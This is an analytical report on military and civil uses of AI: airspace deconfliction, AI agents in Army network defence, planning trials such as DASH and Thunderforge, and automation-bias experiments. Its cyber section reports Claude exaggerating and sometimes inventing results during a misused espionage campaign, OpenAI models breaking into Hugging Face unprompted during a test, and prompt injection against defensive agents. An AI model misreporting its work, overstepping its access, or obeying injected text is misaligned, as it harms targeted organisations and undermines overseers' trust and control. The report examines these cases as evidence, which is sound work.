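Software can make the reservations smaller by representing each flight or shot as a tube through space and time and checking whether any two tubes meet. This is conflict detection with more kinds of traffic. A drone could then pass behind a shell instead of waiting for the whole block to reopen. With 200 users there are 19,900 pairs to check, far too many for staff to check by hand on a map. The US Army's Tactical Airspace Integration System displays the reservations and flags overlaps. In 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a more ambitious programme called ASTARTE, which was meant to propose new routes and firing plans as a battle changed, with tests in simulation and with real aircraft.

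No public evidence shows that any force lets such software clear crewed aircraft and guns without a person's approval. Secrecy makes that a weak finding, but it fits the software's known purpose, which is to find conflicts and suggest ways around them. In one narrow military case, machines do take control. Since 2014 many American F-16 fighters have carried a system that automatically pulls the jet up if it is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot has passed out or lost track of the horizon. The pilot can override the system, which protects only its own aircraft and does not manage airspace.

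Military aircraft often share civil airspace in peacetime, and the latest American change there gave human controllers more to do. FAA head Bryan Bedford told the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) that pilots in mixed traffic around busy airports are no longer allowed to rely on sight to keep clear of one another. Controllers now use radar to separate them.

Some companies supply both civil air traffic and military systems, although the rules for the two overlap less. Palantir supplies Maven and bid for SMART. Thales has sold air traffic systems to both the FAA and the Pentagon, according to The Next Web. Air Space Intelligence says its airline software also supports the US Air Force, though the source for this is a brief Particle.news summary, *FAA Awards $875 Million, 12‑Year Contract to ASI for AI Airspace Management*. In China, CETC makes both civil air traffic systems and military command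 systems. Software that schedules airliners could probably help an air force schedule its transports and refuelling tankers, which also fly planned routes. It would be much less useful for predicting the movements of enemy aircraft, because it wouldn't have their flight plans.

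## AI agents in military and civil network defence

Network defenders have some of the same reasons as airline pilots to delegate to software. Attackers can spread within minutes, and staff can undo many defensive responses. But defenders also face an opponent who is trying to fool their software, and cutting off the wrong network can stop a hospital or a military operation.

### From watching to repair

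Defenders work through five steps. They watch the network by collecting logs, detect suspicious events, and investigate whether an attack is under way and how far it has spread. They then contain the attack by cutting off the affected machines or accounts. Finally, they repair the damage and close the weakness that let the attacker in.

| Step | Usual division of work | If the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
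| Watch | Automated | Evidence is missing later |
| Detect | Automated | Analysts chase a false alarm, or nobody notices the attack |
| Investigate | Assisted: software gathers evidence, analysts judge it | Staff blame the wrong machine or miss others |
| Contain | Automated for single devices and accounts; reserved for people when a whole service would stop | Users lose a service they need |
| Repair | Assisted: software drafts or installs routine fixes, people approve risky ones | The fix breaks a working system |

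Software took over the early steps because of the volume of alerts. Suppose a network raises 2,000 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to investigate. Investigating them all would take 500 hours, which is a day's work for 63 analysts on eight-hour shifts. If an AI agent investigated every alert and passed on only 100, four analysts could check those, but they would not see the other 1,900.

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the US Army's networks, has a prototype tool called Panoptic Junction that studies how a system is built, identifies its weak points and directs monitoring tools to watch them. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025), an article by the command's own public affairs chief, reports that the prototype detected malicious activity 87 percent of the time. The article gives no false alarm rate, so outsiders can't work out how many analysts would be needed to handle the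 tool's alerts.

The US Army now wants AI to do more to contain network breaches, and PLA units seek the same in some of their procurement notices. "We're fantastic at leveraging AI for detection," Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber adviser, said in Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, but he wants agents that also stop the breach.

### How fast attackers move

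The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine they enter to a second. The average for criminal groups fell from 62 minutes in 2023 to 48 in 2024 and 29 in 2025. The fastest intruder in 2025 took 27 seconds.

If software takes five minutes to raise an alert, the alert waits ten minutes for an analyst, and the analyst takes 15 minutes to decide, the response comes after 30 minutes, one minute too late to stop the average intruder. Software that cut off the machine as soon as it raised the alert would act with 24 minutes to spare, but still far too late to stop the intruder who took 27 seconds. Of the three sources of haste, the opponent is the main one here.

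CrowdStrike sells automated defences, counts only the intrusions it sees, and does not isolate the effect of AI. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that intruders discovered in 2024 had been inside networks for a median of 11 days, which suggests that containment is often not the slowest step. An agent that can disconnect a compromised machine in one second does not help until the intrusion is detected.

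In Guzman's *16th Air Force Advances Cyber Defenses*, Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the Air Force's cyber units, says that AI agents cut preparations for an attack from months or years to "minutes and seconds", but he offers no measurements.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI carrying out most of an intrusion. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its model Claude against about 30 organisations. AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. According to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025), the targets included government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers, and the attackers breached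 a small number of them.

*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, calls the attack "fully automated", which is too strong because people chose the targets and approved the main stages. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the attackers had to check its work. The 80 to 90 percent figure is Anthropic's own estimate of how the work was divided, and it doesn't measure how much faster the group was than a human team.

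Models have improved since then. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models solved almost no expert-level attack problems until mid-2025, but 60 percent by late autumn. Dotterrer and colleagues still doubted that agents could sustain an attack through many stages, partly because one OpenAI model had failed every scenario in a benchmark of such attacks. That evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had got onto the internet during a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to complete the test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. CSIS's *Red Kraken* treats the incident as a sign of a new age in cyber strategy.

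### The cost of a wrong disconnection

Whether to cut a machine off before anyone has checked depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *F* the cost of disconnecting a healthy machine, and *M* the extra damage if a compromised machine stays connected until a person has looked. Disconnecting at once is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, that is, when

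*p > F / (F + M)*

The costs below are invented and given in hours of lost work.

| System | Wrong disconnection (*F*) | Waiting during a real attack (*M*) | Disconnect at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Hospital patient records | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Military supply software during a deployment | 27,000 | 3,000 | 90% |

An agent can therefore disconnect laptops on slight suspicion, since 99 false alarms for each real attack would be acceptable. It should be nearly certain of an attack before it disconnects the supply software. Lost hours are also a poor measure of harm to a patient, because a hospital can't reverse that harm by reconnecting the records.

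Ireland's public health service shut down all its computer systems in May 2021 to stop an extortion attack. Hospitals, including some where the attackers had encrypted nothing, returned to paper and cancelled appointments. People made the decision in response to a real attack, so this was not an AI agent's error, but it shows how much containment can add to the harm an attack causes.

A response can also be hard to undo. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start properly, and staff had to repair them by hand. No AI agent was involved, but an agent that changes the settings of many machines at once could cause the same problem.

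*DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era* (Harper, 2026) reports the views of Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for defending the Pentagon's networks. Stanton said that the military must automate configuration changes and use agents to keep pace with adversaries who use AI. But he warned that automated changes to the current networks could have second- and third-order effects on operations. He concluded that the Pentagon must first make its networks simpler and more uniform.

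Part of his answer is "zero trust", a design that assumes any user or device may already be compromised and divides the network into small compartments with a check at each boundary. A field commander could then accept a risk within one compartment without exposing everyone else to it. Compartments reduce *F* in the formula, because a wrong disconnection interrupts less of the network. The Pentagon has given itself until the end of fiscal 2027 to reach its target level of zero trust. Stanton calls it "a dream" to hand such a system to a headquarters without training the people who will run it.

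### American strategy and the limits on agents

On 6 March 2026 the White House released *Cyber Strategy for America*, in which the administration promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" to expand network defence and the disruption of attackers. The document is seven pages long and gives no details on how the government will carry it out, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The national cyber director had said an action plan would accompany the strategy, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) found no sign of one five days after the release.

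Budgets are firmer evidence of intent. US Cyber Command, which conducts both defensive and offensive operations, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). A command official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing". Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, told the House Armed Services Committee that AI would automate work in "lower risk areas" and free specialists for harder tasks.

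In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, said the command was testing several levels of oversight but "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool". He said this in an interview, and by September Ronzelle Green had succeeded him. Novotny was also building systems that let operators switch between models from different suppliers, even Chinese ones, which would keep the command from depending on a single model as the Pentagon had depended on Claude.

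In April 2026, Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people who build and train AI agents for particular jobs, such as data engineer or analyst. By August it had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the Pentagon's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Only a year earlier, the command had planned for semi-autonomous agents by 2033. The task force avoids the leading commercial models, partly because of their running costs.

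Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that it had not yet allowed any agents to "assume risk on their own behalf", according to DefenseScoop. Staff discuss each day which risks a person must decide on and which could be left to an agent. An agent may thus search the network and report what it finds, while a person is responsible for any decision that could disrupt a service or leave an intruder in the network.

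Eubank's descriptions of oversight don't quite match. In August he said that humans were "in and on the loop" (AFCEA, *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI*). In October he said that all work was human-in-the-loop, according to Ceder (2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*), but Ceder also writes that the agents check in with the human team daily. A daily check puts a person in the loop only if the agents take no action between checks. The distinction matters little while agents only read logs, but it would matter a great deal once they could disconnect machines.

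*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how the command trains agents in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network, then lets them into the Army's real network, where it intends to reduce their restrictions step by step. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said in October that no agent had yet strayed, and that the task force had mapped out a complete protection team of agents.

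He also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. He did not describe the job or the quality of the result. If the claim is right, checking the work would take longer than doing it. Six months is about 125 working days, so a reviewer who needed only a tenth of that time would spend more than 12 days checking what the agent produced in two.

Project Griffin, a separate Army pilot, goes further towards automatic containment. The Army wants agents that take defensive action faster than a human can, at first together with an operator and perhaps later alone. Lawrence (2026), in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, lists the safeguards in the Army's request to companies:

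- Administrators can set "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly the system responds.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending higher-level actions within seconds.
- An "undo" function reverses commands that the agents have given.
- The system keeps a complete record of every action.

The thresholds correspond to *p* in the formula, and they will protect a hospital or a supply unit only if whoever sets them knows what each machine is for. The kill switch cannot stop an action that the agent has already completed. These are also requirements rather than features of a working product. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology from more than 100 submissions, for a combined $2.6 million (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). The Army is also trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, according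 to documents obtained by Biddle (2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*).

### The Army's tabletop exercise

Griffin is part of a programme that also includes a discussion exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen senior executives from technology and security companies joined officials from the Army and Cyber Command for half a day. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 of the companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, designed and moderated the exercise.

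The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary used AI to launch repeated waves of attacks, adapting each to the Army's defences faster than people could respond. Each executive proposed ways to cope, and officers then asked questions.

The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) reports that Eubank left the exercise with 19 points to work on, none of which was a product. The most important was a "risk continuum", a policy on how much autonomy agents should have in different circumstances. Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk in wartime than in peacetime. The Army also planned to test existing commercial tools within 30 to 90 days.

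The exercise is poor evidence that defence at human speed is no longer enough, because the organisers wrote that assumption into the scenario. Nobody ran an attack or a defending agent, so the participants could not find out how often an agent would disconnect the wrong machine. Most of the companies sell the kind of product being discussed, and one of them, Amazon Web Services, later won a Griffin award. The format was better suited to finding gaps in policy, which is what Eubank said he took from it.

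The risk continuum resembles General Guetlein's plan to automate Golden Dome further as a threat accelerates, and it has a similar weakness, because a crisis makes attacks more likely but also makes a wrong disconnection more harmful. A game CSIS ran in July illustrates the problem. Members of two House committees played Washington in a 2027 crisis over Taiwan, against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by placing three more tokens there than the other side.

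The agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, then moved to the logistics software that the Americans had left exposed. These durations come from the game's rules, so they don't predict what a real attack would achieve. But the agent was trying to delay American forces, and a defensive agent that wrongly shut down a port's software for three days would cause the same delay.

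### Measured results in defence

The best public measurements of AI agents in network defence concern software repair. In 2016 the research agency DARPA held a contest in which programs found and patched software flaws without human help. Dotterrer and colleagues note that these programs worked only on the file formats and types of flaw specified for the contest.

For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in real open-source programs with a total of 54 million lines of code. Systems from seven teams, which combined language models with older analysis tools, found 54 of the flaws (77 percent) and patched 43, with no human help. In the semi-final a year earlier, systems had found only 37 percent. The finalists' systems also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported that the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit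 a patch and cost about $152 per task.

These totals combine all seven systems, so a defender with only one of them would find fewer flaws. The contest also left out much of the repair work in a live organisation, where staff must check that a patch does not disrupt other programs and then install it on every affected machine.

That later work can be the hardest part of an emergency. Suppose the developers of a programming language used by millions of websites release a fix for a critical flaw. AI may have found the flaw and written the fix within an hour, but each website's owner still has to test and install it, perhaps while attackers use AI to look for vulnerable sites. Owners can gain time without an autonomous agent by restricting access to their sites until they have installed the fix, which would inconvenience visitors but be easy to reverse.

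AI may also increase repair work. A headline beside Matishak's article reports that Microsoft listed nearly 1,000 bugs in its September 2026 update, and that attackers were already exploiting two of them. An organisation that must test fixes before installing them needs to know which are most urgent. Software can help rank the fixes, and a ranking error is easier to correct than a mistaken shutdown.

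No comparable public measurements exist for agents that contain attacks on large live networks. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that laboratory results may not carry over because researchers have trained most such agents by trial and error in simulations that give them complete information, whereas real defenders see only part of the network, often late. An agent trained on one network may also need retraining for a larger or smaller one. Agents based on language models should adapt more easily, but they have their own security problems.

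### New errors and new openings

Eubank argues that telling people to "patch faster" is unrealistic, and that an army which uses AI only to assist its staff will fall further behind. The breakout times support him on letting agents contain single machines without approval, because an analyst who must approve each disconnection will often be too late. They don't support giving agents authority over whole services, where an error would do much more harm.

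Attackers can also tolerate errors that defenders can't. The group that used Claude failed against most of its roughly 30 targets, but its spying still succeeded because it needed only a few. A defensive agent that was wrong about most of the machines it disconnected could do more damage than the intruder. Dotterrer and colleagues add that a single attacker can deploy an agent with little preparation, while a defender has to integrate and test one across an entire organisation. An agent's success in attack is therefore weak evidence that a similarly capable agent is ready for use in defence.

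The agents can become targets. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is reading as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker may therefore be able to influence an agent through the data it examines, a problem known as prompt injection. In a 2025 study that Dotterrer and colleagues cite, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences against such manipulation, with success rates above 90 percent. The problem is acute in network defence because agents must read material that an intruder may have written.

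Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, has the same worry about Griffin. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," he said. The exposure depends on what an agent is allowed to do. An intruder who takes over an agent that can only read logs can hide from it and perhaps steal what it reads. If the agent can also disconnect machines, the intruder could shut them down too. Separate software that the agent cannot change could limit how many machines it disconnects without approval. This would contain the damage while still letting the agent isolate a laptop within seconds.

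## Trials of AI against human planning staff

Planning is one of the safer parts of command to delegate to software, provided that people can check plans as fast as the software writes them. A flawed plan does no harm until a commander approves it and units carry it out, so staff have a chance to find the flaw first, whereas users lose a machine as soon as security software wrongly disconnects it. American and Chinese teams have compared software with human planners in several trials, though most of the published results concern speed.

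### The air tasking cycle

A command staff turns a commander's aims into orders that many units can carry out together without running out of fuel, arriving at the wrong time or getting in one another's way. The US military plans each day of air operations in a 72-hour cycle. A new cycle begins every day, so several are always under way. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examined the stages to see where AI could save time.

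| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Result | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Aims for the day | Outside their study |
| Target development | 60–36 | One ranked list of targets | Keeping a single current list for every headquarters |
| Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | 48–18 | A mission for each target | Gathering information, while experienced people plan |
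| Allocation | 48–18 | A master plan for all the aircraft | Producing the schedule |
| Writing orders | 18–12 | Orders for missions, procedures and airspace | Producing the documents |
| Flying and assessment | From 0 | Missions and damage reports | Outside their study |

These timings date from the Vietnam War, and they make late changes difficult. Staff close the target list 36 hours before flying begins. One of the two authors saw this frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Franks had to wait three or four days to strike a few dozen targets that were already on file but had suddenly become urgent. Aircraft on alert can deal with surprises sooner, but there are few of them.

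Adding a late target usually means taking aircraft from another mission. Those aircraft may then need a different tanker, which was due to refuel other aircraft, and the changes spread through the whole plan. People can rarely work through them all in time, but scheduling software is good at it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that allocation, which now takes 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few hours with such software, including human review.

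If allocation fell from 15 hours to three, and writing the orders from six hours to one, the three-day cycle would shrink by 17 hours, to 55 hours rather than minutes. Faster target development could save more, but staff would still need time to set the day's aims, and crews to prepare after receiving their orders.

The software that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe does not exist yet, and they think the data will be harder to obtain than the algorithms. In one example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a type that only specially qualified pilots may use. A program finds two available pilots and two F-35 jets that can carry two missiles each. If only the squadron knows whether those pilots are qualified, somebody has to ask the squadron, or the program may produce, within seconds, a plan that the squadron cannot fly.

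Outdated data can also get people killed. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from an old spreadsheet, aircraft may bomb the building. A single shared list would prevent this mistake, but any error in it would reach everyone. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that officers may also cross-check less because they assume the software has already done it.

### The three DASH trials

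In 2025 the US Air Force tested new software for planning on a much shorter timescale. Air Force battle managers have minutes to decide how to direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Three experiments in Las Vegas, each called a Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), compared the battle managers' performance with the software's. Each experiment covered a different decision from the Air Force's "Transformational Model", which breaks battle management into separate steps.

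| Trial | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Decide what could be done about an object or event | Baseline | Decisions seven times as fast | Errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2 | Choose weapons for given targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some subtle errors |
| DASH 3 | Write plans of several steps | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% viable for people, 97% for the best tool |

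In DASH 1, four company teams and one Air Force team wrote programs that proposed actions such as a strike, a rescue or a resupply, within limits such as the rules of engagement. American and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated fight with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new programs. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official Air Force article, reports that the software dealt with more than twice as many problems as the people alone and found three times as many valid solutions.

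According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the same mixed staff did both runs, first without the software and then with it. Practice could therefore account for some of the improvement. Having half the staff start with the software would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software.

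In DASH 2, people needed 5 minutes and 20 seconds per plan and the software needed 0.8 seconds, according to Major General Robert Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from these figures that the software was about 400 times as fast. But the general added that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and he blamed them on the developers having only two weeks to write the programs.

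Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports more favourably that the software was as accurate as people. It also says that only 70 percent of one program's recommendations were valid, but that one adjustment would have raised this above 90 percent. The two accounts could both be right if the programs differed widely, or if people also made many mistakes. Readers cannot tell, because the article gives no error rate for the people.

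DASH 3, in September 2025, was the hardest test. American, Canadian and British personnel had an hour to solve problems that included rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base and protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said the software wrote a plan in under one minute and was "up to 90% faster" than traditional methods, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

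Those two statements differ slightly. Cutting 19 minutes by 90 percent leaves 1 minute and 54 seconds, while finishing in under a minute requires a cut of about 95 percent or more. The statements may refer to different tools or problems. It is also unclear whether the fastest tool was the one that scored 97 percent.

### What the 97 percent compares

The 97 percent is the score of the best of the companies' six tools, while the 48 percent is for the human participants in general. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best human team, or the average tool against the average team. The Air Force's article on the trial does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage.

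Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving several services, but most participants had trained for Air Force air operations. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants normally use classified networks and real performance data, but the experiment used only unclassified approximations so that companies could take part.

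People and software both received about 20 pages of briefing material, including tables showing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. Under deliberate time pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it. The software did not, but this advantage matters less against an experienced officer who has used the same weapons data for years.

The winning tool also depended on preparation by its developers, who had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The figure of under one minute does not include this work. In a war, somebody would have to repeat some of it whenever a new data source used a different format. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that much of the military's own data is still in locally kept spreadsheets.

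The simulation also could not fully include weather, so organisers manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. DASH 3 therefore provides little evidence that developers had fixed the kind of weather-related mistake seen in DASH 2. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations, but a plan without invented facts can still be a bad one.

Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that units can execute. If all 13 took equally long, eliminating one would shorten the process by less than 8 percent. The real steps surely differ in length, but making one of them 20 times as fast won't let staff issue orders 20 times as fast.

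Even so, more than half of the human plans in DASH 3 were not viable, which is a poor result for trained personnel. The trial is reasonable evidence that software with well-prepared data can beat people who are stressed and facing an unfamiliar problem, conditions that are common in war. It is much weaker evidence of how software compares with experienced planners doing their usual work. AI models have improved considerably since 2025, so today's tools would probably make fewer errors than those in the table.

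### From writing to checking

General Claude concluded from DASH 2 that a human must stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure plans are viable. The 400-fold figure does not include the time this checking takes. The table assumes that one officer needs two minutes to check a plan, whether a person or a program wrote it. The last row uses the highest output in DASH 2, where two companies' programs each wrote more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

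| Writer | Plans | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 16 min | 6 min | 22 min |
| Software | 3 | About 2 s | 6 min | 6 min |
| Software | 10 | 8 s | 20 min | 20 min |
| Software | 300 | 3 min | 10 h | 10 h 3 min |

Checking the software's ten plans takes longer than people needed to write three. Once the software has written the plans, nearly all the remaining time goes on checking, so faster software would save only seconds. A headquarters could assign more officers to check plans, but that would use up some of the staff it had hoped to save.

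Two minutes may also be too short to check a plan. A checker has to work out why each aircraft is in the plan, which an officer who had written it would already know. To notice that a sensor will not work through tomorrow's cloud, the checker must know about both the sensor and the forecast. Subtle errors are therefore a problem even when they are rare. If each plan has a 97 percent chance of being viable, and errors are independent, a batch of ten will contain at least one bad plan about a quarter of the time. If the chance is 70 percent, almost every batch will contain at least one bad plan, and the average will be three.

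How much time the software saves depends on what the commander wants. A commander who needs only one workable plan can stop at the first that passes, which will usually take a single two-minute check if 97 percent of the tool's plans are workable. Ohlund sees more value in having many options. A bomber might approach a target from several directions, each with different risks and needs for tankers and escorts, and keeping several plans ready would help if the situation changed. But someone would have to compare all the plans to pick the best of ten, which would reduce the time saved.

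A separate program could do part of the checking by rejecting any plan in which an aircraft runs out of fuel or carries a weapon that does not fit. People could then spend their two minutes on whether the plan serves the commander's purpose. The second program can catch only the errors it has the data to detect. If neither program has a record that a pilot is unqualified, both will accept a plan that uses that pilot. Software could also rank the options so that people check only the top three, but this would narrow the commander's choice.

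Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant in DASH 3, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point for her own plan. She had been sceptical beforehand but found that the tools saved time. Used this way, the software gives an officer one draft to finish instead of many plans to approve. This saves less time than a 400-fold increase in speed suggests, but the officer still does some of the planning.

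### A Chinese aide for battalion commanders

Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology, led by Bo Huang, tested a system that combines language models with battlefield data to show a battalion commander where the main dangers are and what information is missing. It does more interpreting than proposing, unlike the programs in DASH 2 and 3. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that the team published its results on 12 March 2026 in the journal *Command Control & Simulation*.

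The test simulated a landing on a defended beach, with troops and armour pushing inland. The comparison group was five military experts who averaged 12 years' service and had research experience in amphibious warfare. With so few people, one slow expert could noticeably change the average. When jamming disrupted communications, the system still recalled important data with more than 90 percent accuracy, and the experts could not match this. As in DASH 3, the computer was better at remembering a large amount of information under pressure. Up to one item in ten could still have been wrong, and an error about an enemy unit's position might matter more than the other nine items together.

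Accounts of the speed result differ. CW Pakistan's article says that the system let the command team act 43 percent faster "than before", which suggests a comparison of the same team with and without it. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* says that the system decided 43 percent faster than experienced commanders. The percentage is also ambiguous. If a decision used to take ten minutes, taking 43 percent less time would cut it to 5 minutes and 42 seconds, while making 43 percent more decisions an hour would cut it to about seven minutes.

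The press accounts give no measure of decision quality, such as how many simulated troops survived. They also describe the system as "deployed", as in the *South China Morning Post*'s headline, *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*. According to CW Pakistan, the researchers had built the system into a command platform that can support a battalion. This goes beyond a laboratory program, but it does not show that ordinary battalions have the system or rely on it.

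An earlier dispute gives reason for caution about press reports on this journal, which belongs to a research institute of a state-owned shipbuilder and defence company. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* drew on another of the journal's papers for a story about a Chinese military laboratory and commercial language models, including one from the technology company Baidu. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 percent in Hong Kong on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argues that the paper showed no link between Baidu's model and the PLA.

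China has since presented software for a task closer to the American air tasking cycle. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), which also relies on the *South China Morning Post*, describes an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets and allocate resources in mass air strikes. Like the PLA's air show displays, this presentation is weaker evidence than even a small trial.

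### Thunderforge

American planning software has moved from experiments into some headquarters. The Pentagon's Thunderforge project, which Scale AI is building, now supplies planning agents to the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary published by Newsroom America, says that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that traditionally takes specialists weeks of coding.

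The same summary reports that planning teams completed "mission analysis" 36 percent faster than control groups, with results of equal or better quality. In mission analysis, staff work out what their superiors want, which forces they have and what limits apply, before they write courses of action. Work that took a control group ten hours would take about six hours and 24 minutes.

The summary attributes the test to "a leading defense research organization" without naming it, then describes an eBook from Scale AI. The company's advertisement, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, claims that AI agents reduce "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 percent, which is a much broader claim than a 36 percent reduction in mission analysis time. If mission analysis took a quarter of all planning time, that reduction would shorten planning as a whole by 9 percent.

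The Air Force planned another series of DASH experiments for 2026, and US Special Operations Command has ordered a prototype for planning joint campaigns from another company, according to DefenseScoop's *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026). A trial that used experienced planners, gave them their usual classified data and included the time taken to check the plan would answer many of the questions DASH 3 left open.

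For now, the Thunderforge result may be the better guide to what a headquarters could gain, despite the vendor's interest in it. That trial used control groups and timed teams until they finished a piece of work, whereas the 400-fold figure from DASH 2 is based only on the time spent writing.

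## Experiments and surveys on people who supervise AI

Armed forces defend planning and targeting software by saying that a person can reject its mistakes. Experiments can measure how often people reject them. Few experiments have tested soldiers, and those that did used simulated decisions, so the military evidence is limited.

### How to measure automation bias

In the usual experiment, a participant first does a task alone, such as deciding whether a pictured aircraft is friendly. The experimenter then shows advice that is sometimes wrong and lets the participant keep or change the answer. Someone who gives up a right answer to follow wrong advice shows automation bias. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Experimenters look for it among people who keep a wrong answer after seeing right advice.

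When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

*weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)*

An analyst who counts 40 vehicles, sees that the software counted 60 and settles on 50 has moved halfway towards the software's count, giving its advice a weight of 0.5. A high weight is a mistake only if the advice is poor. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) cite research in which people moved about 30 percent of the way towards outside advice on average.

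These methods don't count errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine didn't flag it, such as a missile launcher with no box drawn around it. They also miss cases in which the person and the machine make the same mistake, because the person's answer doesn't change.

### The nine-country study

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with ten or seven seconds to answer in each. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.

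Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they could. With AI advice, the rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their competence. But the rates include switches that corrected a mistake, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean more automation bias.

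### The West Point cadets

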